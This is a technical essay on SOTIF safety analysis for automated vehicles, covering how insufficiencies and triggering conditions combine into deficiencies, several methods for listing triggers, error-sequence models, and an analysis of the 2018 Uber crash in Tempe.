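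It is debatable whether a patch is an attack of that sort. Whoever sticks it on the sign never touches the car or its software, and the same overview places the effects of a vehicle's surroundings within ISO 21448. The most practical solution is to ask whether the condition could also arise by accident. An advertising sticker or peeling paint might have a similar effect, and the safety analysis has to cover those. A pattern that only deliberate optimisation could produce is better left to the security analysis, because an attacker chooses the time and place, and nobody can estimate from traffic statistics how often that will happen. The network's brittleness is the same insufficiency in both cases, so the findings of each analysis should be used in the other.

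### Listing triggers with an ontology

Developers need a list of candidate triggers before they can decide what to test. Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency of Autonomous Vehicles*, derive such a list from an ontology, a structured vocabulary of things, their properties and the relations between them. They describe each trigger by its source in the surroundings, the stage of perception it affects and the effect it has there. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, for example, the source was a white trailer against a bright sky. It affected feature extraction, so the camera system missed the trailer.

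Xing and colleagues distinguish two causes of such an error. Physical conditions such as fog can degrade the signal before any algorithm processes it. Or the image can be good, but something hides the object's features or the object looks too much like its background. The pedestrian in the dark coat involves both, since the sun reduces the contrast and the coat resembles the road.

The ontology has three groups of sources:

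- objects the vehicle has to respond to, such as pedestrians and cartons
- objects it should ignore, such as leaves
- conditions that change the whole scene, such as rain and light

The analyst compares each property of a source with each property of a perception stage, assumes the worst case, and rates how strong the effect would be. For a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, a carton that reflects very little light gets the worst rating for its effect on the intensity of the returning signal. The analyst then ranks the resulting conditions by likelihood and by how critical the error would be.

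The researchers applied the method to their own automated road sweeper. Its camera recognises pedestrians and cyclists, and two lidars detect other obstacles. The vehicle does not combine the camera and lidar data. The researchers derived 87 triggering conditions from seven sources and tested 20 typical ones on a campus road. Before those tests, they ran three control tests with ordinary obstacles and pedestrians to check that the functions worked.

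| Result in the field test | Number of conditions |
|---|---|
| Collision or near-collision | 2 |
| Risky behaviour after a wrong classification | 6 |
| Hesitation in front of a pedestrian | 5 |
| Unintended but harmless behaviour | 2 |
| No confirmed effect | 5 |

Eight of the 20 conditions provoked risky behaviour. The paper describes the two most serious cases as collisions in one place and as near-collisions in which the safety driver intervened in another.

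One of the other six conditions, strong sunlight behind a pedestrian at nightfall, closely resembles the example of the missed pedestrian. The camera did not recognise the person and the lidar reported a static obstacle, so the sweeper tried to drive round the pedestrian instead of stopping and waiting. A streetlamp behind a pedestrian at night had no confirmed effect. The test shows that light behind a pedestrian can be a triggering condition for a real vehicle, though it might not be one with a different camera and network.

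The results for combined conditions are less clear. When traffic barrels hid a pedestrian's legs, the sweeper behaved riskily. When the pedestrian also wore clothes similar in colour to the barrels, which should have made recognition harder, the sweeper only hesitated. The paper gives one result per condition, so this difference may be due to chance.

The researchers did not choose the 20 conditions at random, so the results do not show that three quarters of all 87 have an effect. The choice of seven sources also limits the list of 87. For example, a dog could not appear on it until someone added animals. The researchers consider a theoretical analysis of the recognition algorithm impractical, so they reason from features such as colour, texture and shape. If a network relies on features that no person would think of, the method will not find the corresponding triggers.

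### Listing triggers from unsafe commands

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. Analysts start from a hazard and work back to the commands that could bring it about. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, extended the method to find triggering conditions and tried it on a model of a driverless car. Their analysis had five steps:

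1. They chose one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and named two kinds of behaviour that lead to it: the car does not brake to a standstill, or it leaves its lane towards someone nearby.
2. They drew the control structure, with its sensors, controllers and actuators.
3. For each command, they asked what would happen if it were missing, wrong, too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or not long enough. This produced 14 unsafe commands. They set aside two that concerned human remote operators.
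4. They described how each of the remaining 12 could come about, which gave 103 loss scenarios. In one of these, the car estimates its own motion poorly, its motion controller issues no braking command, and the car hits the pedestrian.
5. They removed the scenarios that functional safety already covers, such as failures of control units or communication networks. For the 55 that remained, they described possible triggers in the car's surroundings.

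Graubohm and colleagues linked the 55 scenarios to 18 example triggers, including low sun, rain, a wet road and dirt on the vehicle. Some triggers could explain more than 40 scenarios each, and some scenarios had as many as 14 possible triggers. They also recorded an insufficiency for every link. For example, low sun can blind the sensors, and the perception system may not be robust enough against this because of its sensor technology. An engineer who later changes the sensor can use these links to find all the scenarios to recheck.

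STPA depends heavily on its first step, in which the analysts must identify the hazards themselves. If they had forgotten that the car might leave its lane, they would have found none of the commands that cause it to do so, and they could have missed any trigger that matters only for swerving.

Other researchers have objected that STPA offers so little guidance that it turns into random brainstorming. Graubohm and colleagues reply that the search is systematic, because each scenario directs it to a particular cause. This is convincing for the route from the hazard to the faulty perception. It is less convincing for the last step, finding the trigger, because an analyst still has to think of conditions such as low sun. Graubohm and colleagues chose the 18 triggers to cover the main dimensions, not to be exhaustive, and did not test them on a vehicle. They leave open whether anyone can check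 how thorough such an analysis is, and whether it would remain manageable for a complete car.

### Listing triggers from the function's design

The developers of the braking robot took a third approach, starting from the function itself. They divided it into sensing, perception algorithms, decision and actuation, and described a simple ODD consisting of a one-way road with a stationary object at the end, clear weather and dry asphalt. They then varied this ODD using conditions from a database based on published road and weather classifications. Each level of the database is more specific than the one above it, for example going from weather to rain and then to light, medium or heavy rain.

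For each condition that made sense in the ODD, they discussed with domain experts which part of the function it would affect. Their analysis sheet contains these entries, among others:

| Condition | Part affected | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow, with visibility below 0.5 km | Sensing: the lidar range shrinks | Collision, because the robot detects the object too late |
| Heavy fog, with visibility below 0.2 km | Sensing: fog particles look like objects | Braking for nothing |
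| Heavy rain, above 7.6 mm per hour | Actuation: the wheels have less grip | Collision, because the robot stops too late |

The approach is useful because it covers the brakes as well as the perception system and sets numerical limits that a tester can reproduce. Its main gap is that, in the first round, the developers added only one condition at a time to make the cause of each hazard easier to identify. Such an analysis would not flag a dark coat or low sun as a triggering condition, because the network misses the pedestrian only when both are present.

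Testing every combination of conditions is hardly practical, because a list of 100 conditions yields 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Engineers who understand the design can pick out the pairs worth testing, such as two conditions that both reduce the contrast of the camera image. To do this, they need to know what the element depends on, and they know this far better for a lidar than for a neural network.

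### Triggers that no list contains

All three methods start from a description of the world in words. Abrecht and colleagues point out that such a description can only be coarse. The possible combinations of pixels are practically infinite, so nobody can specify them all. No ontology or weather classification lists the exact arrangement of pixels that makes a network miss an ordinary pedestrian in daylight.

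A list can also go out of date. *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a guide from the German car industry association VDA, warns that a SOTIF analysis rests largely on defined operating conditions and loses significance if the environment changes or was never fully known. A list compiled before electric scooters became common would probably not include them. Developers can add scooters once they have seen one, but they cannot tell from the old list that scooters are missing.

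## A deficiency as the two combined

Zeller's extended fault trees, which he first published in 2022, treat a weakness and its trigger as one cause. Zeller defines this combination, the deficiency, in words. As a formula, the definition becomes:

D = I AND T

Here *I* means that the element has the insufficiency, *T* that the triggering condition is present, and *D* that the deficiency is present. For the braking car, *I* is the network's inability to separate dark figures from glare, and *T* is a pedestrian in a dark coat in the car's path with a low sun ahead.

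The insufficiency *I* lasts much longer than the triggering condition *T*. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes insufficiencies that developers introduce at design time and that triggering conditions activate at run time. The network keeps its weakness even when the car is parked, and loses it only when someone changes its weights. The triggering condition lasts a few seconds, so the deficiency *D* is true only for those seconds. When engineers list deficiencies in advance, they mean kinds of events that could occur, just as they list "the brake actuator does not respond" while every actuator still works.

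Both *I* and *T* depend on what counts as hazardous behaviour, which ISO leaves undefined. Putze and colleagues define it starting from harm to people. For them, a hazard is any potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour is behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard.

### Three claims in one formula

The formula contains three claims about causes:

- The weakness alone causes no error.
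- The circumstance alone causes no error.
- The weakness and the circumstance together cause one.

"Error" here means a discrepancy between a computed value and the true or specified one, a definition Czarnecki and Kuwajima take from ISO 26262. For perception, the true value is what is on the street, so a missed pedestrian is an error even if no part is faulty.

To test the claims, engineers need a second network that differs in the suspected weakness. Suppose they train one on thousands of dark coats in low sun and get these results:

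| | Light coat at noon | Dark coat against low sun |
|---|---|---|
| **New network** | detected | detected |
| **Network in the braking car** | detected | missed |

The deficiency is present only in the bottom right cell. An accident provides an observation for that cell only, so a single accident is not enough to show that the cause had two parts.

### Errors without a trigger

The claim that the weakness alone causes no error is hardest to defend for neural networks, because they also miss people in ordinary conditions, where nobody can name a trigger. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) allows for such errors in its model of a perception system with two sensors. The first sensor misses 0.5% of objects even when they are of normal size and in full view. This figure is invented, but it is deliberately above zero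 because the model describes objects rather than pixels, and so must allow for errors that none of its conditions explain.

Calling the exact arrangement of pixels the trigger would save the claim but give nobody anything to look for. It is more useful to admit a second source of misses:

missed pedestrian = (I AND T) OR U

*U* stands for the misses without a nameable trigger. A list of deficiencies, however long, covers only the part in brackets.

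### Circumstances that would defeat any sensor

The new network detects the pedestrian in the dark coat, which shows that the coat and the sun do not cause the miss by themselves. This argument requires a better design for comparison, and sometimes none seems to exist. For example, a child might run out from behind a parked van three metres ahead of the car. No sensor on the car had a line of sight to the child before then, so the circumstance alone appears to be the cause.

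But a car that slowed down beside parked vans might have stopped in time. The insufficiency is then in the planner's rule for choosing speed, not in the sensors. The claim still holds because the engineer finds the weakness in a different element. It would fail only if no reasonable design could have prevented the collision, and then it would be odd to call the design insufficient.

### Triggers named after the event

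The claim about the combination becomes true by definition if an engineer names each failing picture as its own trigger. A trigger can predict failures only if it also covers untested pictures. Suppose the developers derive "dark coat and low sun" from the misses in one month of test drives, then stage 50 new approaches that fit the description. If the network misses the pedestrian in 40 of them, the description is useful for predicting failures. If it misses the pedestrian in only one, the coat and the sun were probably a coincidence.

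### The AND as an approximation

In the successful test, the network still detected the pedestrian in ten of the 50 approaches. Even within one approach, it may miss the pedestrian in seven pictures out of ten and detect them in the other three, with the same coat and light. The network always gives the same output for the same picture, so the pictures must differ in some way, perhaps because an arm swings forward or a thin cloud passes. A complete description of such differences would make the AND exact, but it would have to include millions of pixel values.

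Gansch and colleagues therefore replace strict causes with probabilistic ones, where a cause need not produce its effect because factors outside the model may suppress the effect. In their invented figures, small size and heavy occlusion are both triggers for the first sensor. The sensor misses 4.95% of objects that are both small and largely hidden, about ten times the rate under normal conditions, whereas with a strict AND it would miss all of them.

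*SOTIF-Analysis Using Fuzzy Cause Trees* (2025) proposes using fuzzy logic to describe the relation between triggers and insufficiencies. In fuzzy logic, a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1, and a common rule gives an AND the lowest degree among its parts. If the sun is "low" to degree 0.8 and the coat is "dark" to degree 0.5, the trigger that combines them is present to degree 0.5. This suits conditions that vary gradually, such as the height of the sun. An analyst still needs an error rate measured under those conditions to know what share of pedestrians the network misses, because a degree of 0.5 does not mean that it misses half of them.

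*D* = *I* AND *T* is best read as a claim that a certain kind of miss requires both an insufficiency and a triggering condition. It does not predict the network's output for each picture.

### Concerns, deficiencies and failures

Several other terms describe steps on the way to the same accident, or to one that looks just like it:

| Term | Example in the braking car |
|---|---|
| Safety concern | The training pictures contain hardly any dark coats in low sun |
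| Insufficiency | The network cannot separate dark figures from glare |
| Deficiency | The network has this weakness, and a pedestrian in a dark coat is in front of the low sun |
| Output insufficiency | The object list omits the pedestrian |
| Fault | A memory cell is stuck at a wrong value |
| Failure | The network omits a pedestrian in plain view because of the stuck cell |

Unlike a safety concern, a deficiency is always specific to where the vehicle operates. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) note in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that fog and heavy rain have a large effect on the safe operation of a driverless regional train but are generally no concern for automated vehicles inside a factory. If an obstacle detector on the train and one in the factory have the same lack of robustness, only the one on the train will have a deficiency that involves fog.

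Zeller and Schnitzer base the safety argument for their train on safety concerns rather than deficiencies, and aim to show that the developers have sufficiently reduced each concern. This lets them begin without a list of triggers, but they still need one later. The project could not show that it had dealt with "unreliability in corner cases", because doing so would have required a method for identifying those cases.

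The deficiency causes the output insufficiency, but because the AND is only approximate, the network may still detect the pedestrian in a picture where the deficiency is present. A stuck memory cell can also produce exactly the same object list as a deficiency, and neither the planner nor an engineer who sees only the list can distinguish the two causes.

Zeller says that deficiencies can lead to a malfunction or to malfunctioning behaviour. The second term is loose here, because ISO 26262 measures malfunctioning behaviour against the design intent. ISO 21448 describes intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal, given the inherent limits of the components and technology. On a strict reading, a network that misses a person in a dark coat because of those limits is behaving as intended. Zeller avoids this problem elsewhere in the same talk by using the term "hazardous behaviour".

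### The comparison with a dormant fault

An insufficiency corresponds to what Avižienis and colleagues call a dormant fault, and a trigger corresponds to whatever activates that fault. A deficiency therefore corresponds to an active fault.

Ordinary fault trees usually leave out the activation, which does little harm for hardware. The program may read a stuck memory cell thirty times a second, so the fault becomes active almost as soon as it arises, and an analyst can write "cell stuck" instead of "cell stuck AND program reads cell". But the weakness with dark coats is in the car from the first day and may have no effect for months. How much it matters depends mainly on how often the trigger occurs, so an entry without the trigger would leave out the more informative half.

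A programming mistake resembles a deficiency more closely than a stuck cell does. Suppose a line in the planner's code mishandles a speed of exactly zero, so that after stopping at a crossing, the car ignores the next pedestrian. Every car of the series contains the mistake, but it has no effect until the car stops. Written as *I* AND *T*, this case looks the same as that of the dark coat.

The likeness supports ISO's remark that one could interpret insufficiencies as systematic faults. Zeller and Schnitzer lean the same way when they describe AI technologies as a source of new systematic failures. But a programmer can change the line of code to meet the requirement it violates, whereas the network has no correct version to compare it with or return to. Retraining it on more dark coats may reduce those misses and add others elsewhere.

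ISO's remark is therefore accurate about how the causes work, and its decision to keep insufficiencies apart makes sense for choosing remedies. Some cases fit either label, such as when a requirement called for five thousand pictures of dark coats and the developers forgot to collect them.

### Rival uses of the word

Siemens does not use "deficiency" consistently. In its 2022 patent application, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree*, the company calls the misclassification of a stop sign a deficiency of the machine-learning algorithm. Under the definition in Zeller's talk, the misclassification is an output insufficiency, and the deficiency is the combination of insufficiency and triggering condition that produces it.

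The granted patent, *Computer-implemented method for generating a component fault and deficiency tree* (2024), includes three different uses among its claims:

| What the deficiency can be | Counterpart in the formula |
|---|---|
| A weakness or limitation together with a triggering condition | *I* AND *T* |
| An insufficiency of a decision algorithm | *I* alone |
| An incorrect classification | the resulting error |

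Patent claims define what the owner wants to protect, so Siemens had reason to keep the term "deficiency" broad, but this breadth causes trouble in a safety analysis. An entry that reads "stop sign classified wrongly" doesn't show whether snow, a sticker or an unfamiliar design was to blame. It also blurs the difference between the two remedies that Siemens suggests. Adding suitable pictures to the training data reduces the weakness, while a second data source, such as another camera, leaves it unchanged but gives the car another chance to recognise the sign.

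Fu and colleagues similarly shift between meanings of "insufficiency". They describe an output insufficiency as an erroneous state of a component, such as a missed object, yet they also give "fails to detect a pedestrian" as an example of a functional insufficiency. They concentrate on outputs for a practical reason, because finding root causes requires detailed knowledge of the hardware and software, which people studying another company's car from outside do not have. These people can see on the display that a pedestrian is missing, which makes it tempting to call the visible error an insufficiency, the name for its cause.

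From here on, "deficiency" means the combination of insufficiency and trigger, as in Zeller's talk.

### One weakness with several triggers

A weakness rarely has only one trigger. If the network cannot separate dark figures from a background with little contrast, a grey coat in fog or black clothes on an unlit road may defeat it too. With *T*₁, *T*₂ and *T*₃ for the three circumstances, ordinary logic gives:

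I AND (T₁ OR T₂ OR T₃) = (I AND T₁) OR (I AND T₂) OR (I AND T₃)

The left side describes one weakness with three triggers, and the right side describes three deficiencies. Both are true of the same car, but an engineer who reads the left side will look for a network that copes better with low contrast, while one who reads the right side may start three separate repairs.

### One trigger for several weaknesses

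Putze and colleagues describe one circumstance that exposes two weaknesses. An automated car is driving behind a truck with sheets of ice on it. The car's sensors can observe the load of other vehicles only to a limited extent, so the car does not adjust its distance. The developers have also specified an inadequate evasive manoeuvre for falling loads, which better sensors would not improve. Ice on the truck activates the first weakness and falling ice activates the second. These are strictly two triggering conditions, but both come from the same truck.

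Shared triggers are most dangerous where the designers rely on two elements to back each other up. ISO calls an insufficiency "multiple-point" if it leads to hazardous behaviour only in conjunction with insufficiencies of other elements. Suppose the braking car had a lidar as well as its camera, and failed to brake only if both missed the pedestrian. Heavy rain (*T*) activates a weakness of the camera (*I*₁) and a weakness of the lidar (*I*₂). The two deficiencies then combine like this:

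(I₁ AND T) AND (I₂ AND T) = I₁ AND I₂ AND T

The rain appears only once on the right. If an analyst has recorded the deficiencies only as *D*₁ and *D*₂, the shared rain is no longer visible and the two look independent. If it rains heavily on 1 approach in 100, and both sensors always miss the pedestrian when it does, each deficiency has a probability of 1 in 100. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 10,000, but the car will fail on 1 approach in 100.

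Gansch and colleagues include such a shared trigger in their model. Dense traffic impairs one sensor directly and the other indirectly, because it hides objects from view.

### Whether to merge the two

Zeller says one benefit of his method is that a deficiency combines an insufficiency and its trigger in one abstraction. In the same talk, he leaves open whether this is always appropriate and suggests that separate elements would suit some cases better. An obvious candidate is a trigger shared by several insufficiencies.

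Combining an insufficiency and its triggering condition gives the safety team a single entry that can be listed alongside ordinary failures, so one analysis can cover both. It also lets engineers record a problem they do not yet understand, which is common with neural networks. Suppose test drivers report that the network misses workers near roadworks at dusk, but nobody knows whether the barriers, the flashing lights or the reflective jackets are responsible, or what in the network reacts to them. The team can still record "misses workers at roadworks at dusk" the same day. If an analyst had to separate the insufficiency from the triggering condition, they would have to guess at both.

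Combining weaknesses and triggers into deficiencies no longer saves entries when the same triggers can activate several weaknesses. An analyst who lists four weaknesses and five triggers separately has nine entries. If every trigger can activate every weakness, listing the combinations takes 20.

A merged entry also lists the weather under a component of the system. In its patent application, Siemens assigns deficiencies to individual components, but Graubohm and colleagues observe that triggering conditions are by definition part of a scenario, which is a reason to place them in the vehicle's surroundings. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a country where people often drive towards a low sun in winter, the engineers have to revise the network's entry even though the network hasn't changed. Keeping triggers separate makes it easier to see what a new market changes. It also helps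 with the analysis of common triggering conditions, one of the ISO 21448 methods that Conrad and Schildbach select for their study, because that analysis requires the triggers to be visible.

Gansch and colleagues first separate insufficiencies from triggers in a fault tree, where triggers are basic events that activate a sensor's insufficiency. They credit this approach to Zeller's 2022 work. They then redraw the tree as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each effect. They keep the triggers but remove the active insufficiencies, which they regard as auxiliary constructs and not as actual causes. The network represents the sensor's insufficiency only through the table that gives the sensor's miss rate under each condition.

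This makes sense for a car on the road. The network's weights do not change during a drive, so *I* is true throughout and *I* AND *T* reduces to *T*. To estimate how often the car will miss a pedestrian in a dark coat, an analyst needs to know how often the trigger occurs and how often the network then fails. *I* changes only when the developers replace the network. If they retrain the network on more examples of dark coats, the miss rates in Gansch and colleagues' table will change, but the diagram will not show which weakness the retraining was meant to remove.

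## How a deficiency leads to hazardous behaviour

An object list that omits a pedestrian hurts nobody by itself. The cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448 describes the steps from an insufficiency to an injury. For the pedestrian in the dark coat, they are:

1. **Activation:** the coat and the low sun activate the network's insufficiency.
2. **Output insufficiency:** the network's object list omits the pedestrian.
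3. **Hazardous behaviour:** the planner sends no command, so the car drives on without braking. This causes a hazard, the possibility of hitting someone.
4. **Hazardous event:** the car behaves this way while a pedestrian is in its path.
5. **Harm:** neither the driver nor the pedestrian reacts in time, and the car hits the pedestrian.

ISO treats the hazard as the source of the harm, and the dangerous situation and the lack of control over it as contributing factors. A deficiency may not lead to harm, for example if the driver brakes or a radar detects a pedestrian that the perception model missed.

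Hazardous behaviour and the hazardous event are hard to separate here, because the pedestrian who helps to trigger the miss is also the person in danger. The difference is clearer when a network detects a pedestrian who isn't there and the car brakes hard. The braking is hazardous behaviour, but it leads to no hazardous event on an empty road, whereas it does if a lorry is close behind.

### Single-point and multiple-point insufficiencies

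A single-point insufficiency leads directly to hazardous behaviour once a trigger activates it, whereas a multiple-point insufficiency also requires insufficiencies in other elements. ISO notes that the classification depends on the system's architecture, so an insufficiency in the same network can be single-point in one car and multiple-point in another.

Suppose the braking car also has a radar that detects pedestrians. The planner needs a rule for cases in which the two sensors disagree:

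| The car brakes if | Network misses a pedestrian | Network reports a pedestrian who isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| the camera network reports a pedestrian (no radar) | single-point | single-point |
| either sensor reports a pedestrian | multiple-point | single-point |
| both sensors report a pedestrian | single-point | multiple-point |

If the planner requires both sensors to agree before braking, it prevents needless braking, but the car doesn't brake for anyone whom either sensor misses. An analyst therefore needs to know the planner's rule to classify the network's weakness in detecting people in dark coats.

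ISO's definition of a multiple-point insufficiency mentions only insufficiencies of other elements. If the radar gives no output because a chip has failed, the car still does not brake, but the cause is an insufficiency combined with a fault. Such combinations are a good reason to analyse deficiencies and failures in the same fault tree.

### Malfunctioning and hazardous behaviour

Zeller's "malfunctioning behaviour" has the same place in the chain as "hazardous behaviour" in ISO 21448, which replaced the first term with the second in the definition of a hazard. When a deficiency is the cause, one can therefore read Zeller's term as "hazardous behaviour" without changing the analysis.

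Behaviour can be hazardous even when it matches the design, as when a car designed to respond to pedestrians only at crossings hits someone elsewhere. "Hazardous" is therefore the better word for the top event of a fault tree that includes deficiencies.

### How many missed pictures cause a collision

The braking car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and can brake at 7 m/s². A pedestrian is in its path 40 metres ahead. To stop, the car needs

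*v*² / 2*b* = 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 13.8 metres

This leaves about 26.2 metres, which the car covers in 1.9 seconds. If the network processes ten pictures a second and the brakes act without delay, the network can miss the pedestrian in the first 18 pictures and the car will still stop in time.

| Pictures missed before the first detection | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Stops about 25 metres before the pedestrian |
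| 18 | Stops about 1 metre before the pedestrian |
| 19 | Hits the pedestrian at about 5 km/h |
| 25 | Hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h |
| 29 | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h, without having braked |

The limit of 18 misses also depends on the rest of the car and on the road. If the computer and brakes take half a second to respond, the limit falls to 13. On a wet road that halves the car's deceleration, it is 8, even with no response delay. Changing the brake system or the planner can therefore make the same network errors dangerous or harmless.

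### Error sequences and error patterns

ISO's model has no concept for this build-up over time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima add one in STEAM, the SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model. They define a hazardous error sequence as a series of errors over time that results from an element's insufficiency and leads to hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a class of such sequences, for example "at least 19 missed pictures during one approach". Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe the vehicle's behaviour in the same way, because a brief gap in braking is harmless if the car can make up for it by braking harder.

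One error sequence can cause another in a later component. If the detector keeps losing a pedestrian, the motion predictor may predict the wrong path, and the planner may then choose the wrong speed. Prediction errors are harder to define than missed objects because several futures are possible. Czarnecki and Kuwajima count it as an error if the predictor leaves out a likely future, such as another car turning where a turn is plausible.

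The size of an error matters as well as its duration. In one of their calculations, a car always brakes 14% less than its planner calculates, yet it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres. Even at half the required braking, the overshoot is under 2 metres. The overshoot is small because the planner keeps recalculating from the remaining distance and commands more braking as the car gets closer. By their formula, a speed estimate 29% too low would halve the braking. A constant error of that size is thus less dangerous than losing the obstacle entirely for a few seconds.

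### Reasoning backwards from the brakes

MoSAFE, the Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors, starts from unsafe braking and works back to the detector errors that permit it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima demonstrate the method on a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car should brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres behind the vehicle. Its planner continually calculates the braking it needs from the speed *v* and the distance *d*:

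required braking = *v*² / 2(*d* − 5 m)

If the car loses time, this value rises, up to a limit of 8 m/s².

They first leave out the sensors and interrupt the braking in a simple model of the car's motion. During an interruption, the model assumes that the car accelerates at 1 m/s² until it is back at 15 m/s, as if the road were clear. In one example, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s. A single interruption at the worst moment needs only 2.39 seconds to do the same. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely here on a theorem, whose proof they leave out, that one interruption can always replace several and result in a faster impact. They can therefore calculate the shortest total interruption for each level of severity:

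| Severity for the car's front-seat occupants | Impact speed | Shortest total interruption |
|---|---|---|
| S0: no injuries | up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 to 2.29 s |
| S1: light or moderate injuries | 5.3 to 7.8 m/s | 2.29 to 2.76 s |
| S2: severe injuries, survival probable | 7.8 to 10.3 m/s | 2.76 to 3.57 s |
| S3: life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | 10.3 to 15 m/s | 3.57 to 7.83 s |

These classes apply to people wearing seat belts inside the car, so the speeds would be far too lenient for a pedestrian.

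The approach lasts at most 15 seconds, or 150 steps of a tenth of a second. The car cannot hit the vehicle if its braking stops in fewer than 19 of them. From there, the analysis goes back through the system one element at a time:

- **Planner:** it fails to brake in exactly those steps in which the tracker, the program that follows objects over time, reports no vehicle. A collision therefore requires at least 19 misses by the tracker.
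- **Tracker:** it keeps a vehicle on its list for several pictures after the detector has lost it. This can remove misses but never add any, so the detector must also have missed the vehicle at least 19 times.
- **Detector:** the analysis stops here, because nobody can write down which pictures make a neural network miss a vehicle. Developers have to measure how often the pattern occurs.

At each element, the method involves finding the weakest precondition, which is the full set of input errors that would produce the given bad output. This set is hard to describe for the tracker, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima use a larger, simpler one. The larger set may include harmless cases, such as 19 scattered misses that the tracker bridges, but it leaves out no dangerous ones, because fewer than 19 misses cannot cause a collision.

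This requirement is more useful than an average error rate. A detector that misses 18 of the 150 pictures (12%) causes no collision in this scenario, but one that misses 1% on average could cause a collision if all its misses fell on the same approaches. The paper gives the threshold for the most severe class as 36 misses in one place and 35 in another.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima also conclude that developers can show that a system is safe by measuring how often the hazardous pattern occurs in each kind of situation, without identifying triggering conditions. They concede that knowing the trigger may help to remedy the insufficiency. Using their method, the braking car's developers would learn how many misses are too many, but not that the dark coat causes them.

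The method also works only if people can interpret the inputs and outputs of the system's elements. In a system made mainly of neural networks, the parts may exchange only long lists of numbers with no agreed meaning. An analyst then cannot state what the planner would have to receive for the car to miss its braking point, and so cannot reason backward from that failure.

### A check in the simulator

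The calculation assumes exact measurements of distance and speed and no reaction time. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore compared the method with WISE-ADS, a complete driving system that uses a lidar and a neural network, in a detailed simulator. They first adjusted the model to the system's brakes and delays. For this shorter approach of at most 56 pictures, the model predicted that missing 7 pictures at the start would be safe. If the system had already detected the stationary vehicle, the tracker would compensate for another 9 missed pictures, for a total of 16.

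They then deleted the vehicle from the detector's output for 23 to 27 pictures in a row, at the moment the model identified as worst, and ran each case 100 times:

| Consecutive pictures missed | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|
| 23 | 0% |
| 24 | 17% |
| 27 | 100% |

The model's limit of 16 was cautious, mainly because the simulated car accelerated less during the gap than the model assumed. The 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. The search would probably have taken far longer without the model to show which moments and lengths to try.

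Czarnecki and Kuwajima then propose 24 misses as the threshold for this system. This is less cautious than the limit of 16, which follows from the model's assumptions, because the range from 17 to 23 is based on a small experiment in one scenario. Zero collisions in 100 runs are still compatible with a collision probability of up to about 3%, and the runs covered only unbroken gaps.

### The collision in Tempe

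On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defects that could have affected the car. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

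Unlike the network in the braking example, this system did detect the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before the impact. It then repeatedly changed its mind about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
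| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |

The system's classification of a person pushing a bicycle was unstable, and the system ignored an object's previous positions whenever its class changed. After each change, the system therefore treated the moving pedestrian as stationary. When the class stayed the same for a moment, it assumed that she was a vehicle or bicycle travelling along the lane she was in. A stable classification would have made the loss of earlier positions harmless, and keeping those positions could have made up for much of the instability. In ISO's terms, these two weaknesses look like multiple-point insufficiencies.

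The specification also had a gap. The system assigned no goal, such as crossing the road, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Streetsblog (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The system could still have predicted the pedestrian's path from her speed, but only if it had continually classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did. The triggering condition was therefore roughly a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. There is little reason to add darkness to this condition, since the radar and the lidar both detected her more than 5 seconds before the impact.

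In STEAM's terms, the hazardous error sequence was a series of wrong predictions, with no missed objects. A rough calculation shows how long it could last before the car could no longer stop in time. A car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 m/s) and braking at 7 m/s², the maximum Uber allowed, needs 29 metres to stop, so it has to start braking 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise hit. Uber also limited how fast the braking could build up, to 5 m/s³, which increases the stopping distance to about 42 metres and the time needed to about 2.1 seconds. At that point, the system still expected a bicycle to stay in the next lane.

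The system recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent it with the braking it was permitted. Two design decisions then kept it from braking hard. Uber had the system suppress planned braking for the first second of an emergency, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms. After that, it would brake up to its limit only if this could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, even if braking hard would have softened the impact. Braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before the impact would have roughly halved the impact speed of 39 mph, if the brakes had acted at once.

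Accounts differ on when the system warned the operator. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the system alerted the operator while it suppressed the braking. Streetsblog puts the alarm at 0.2 seconds before impact, which better fits the NTSB's description of the design.

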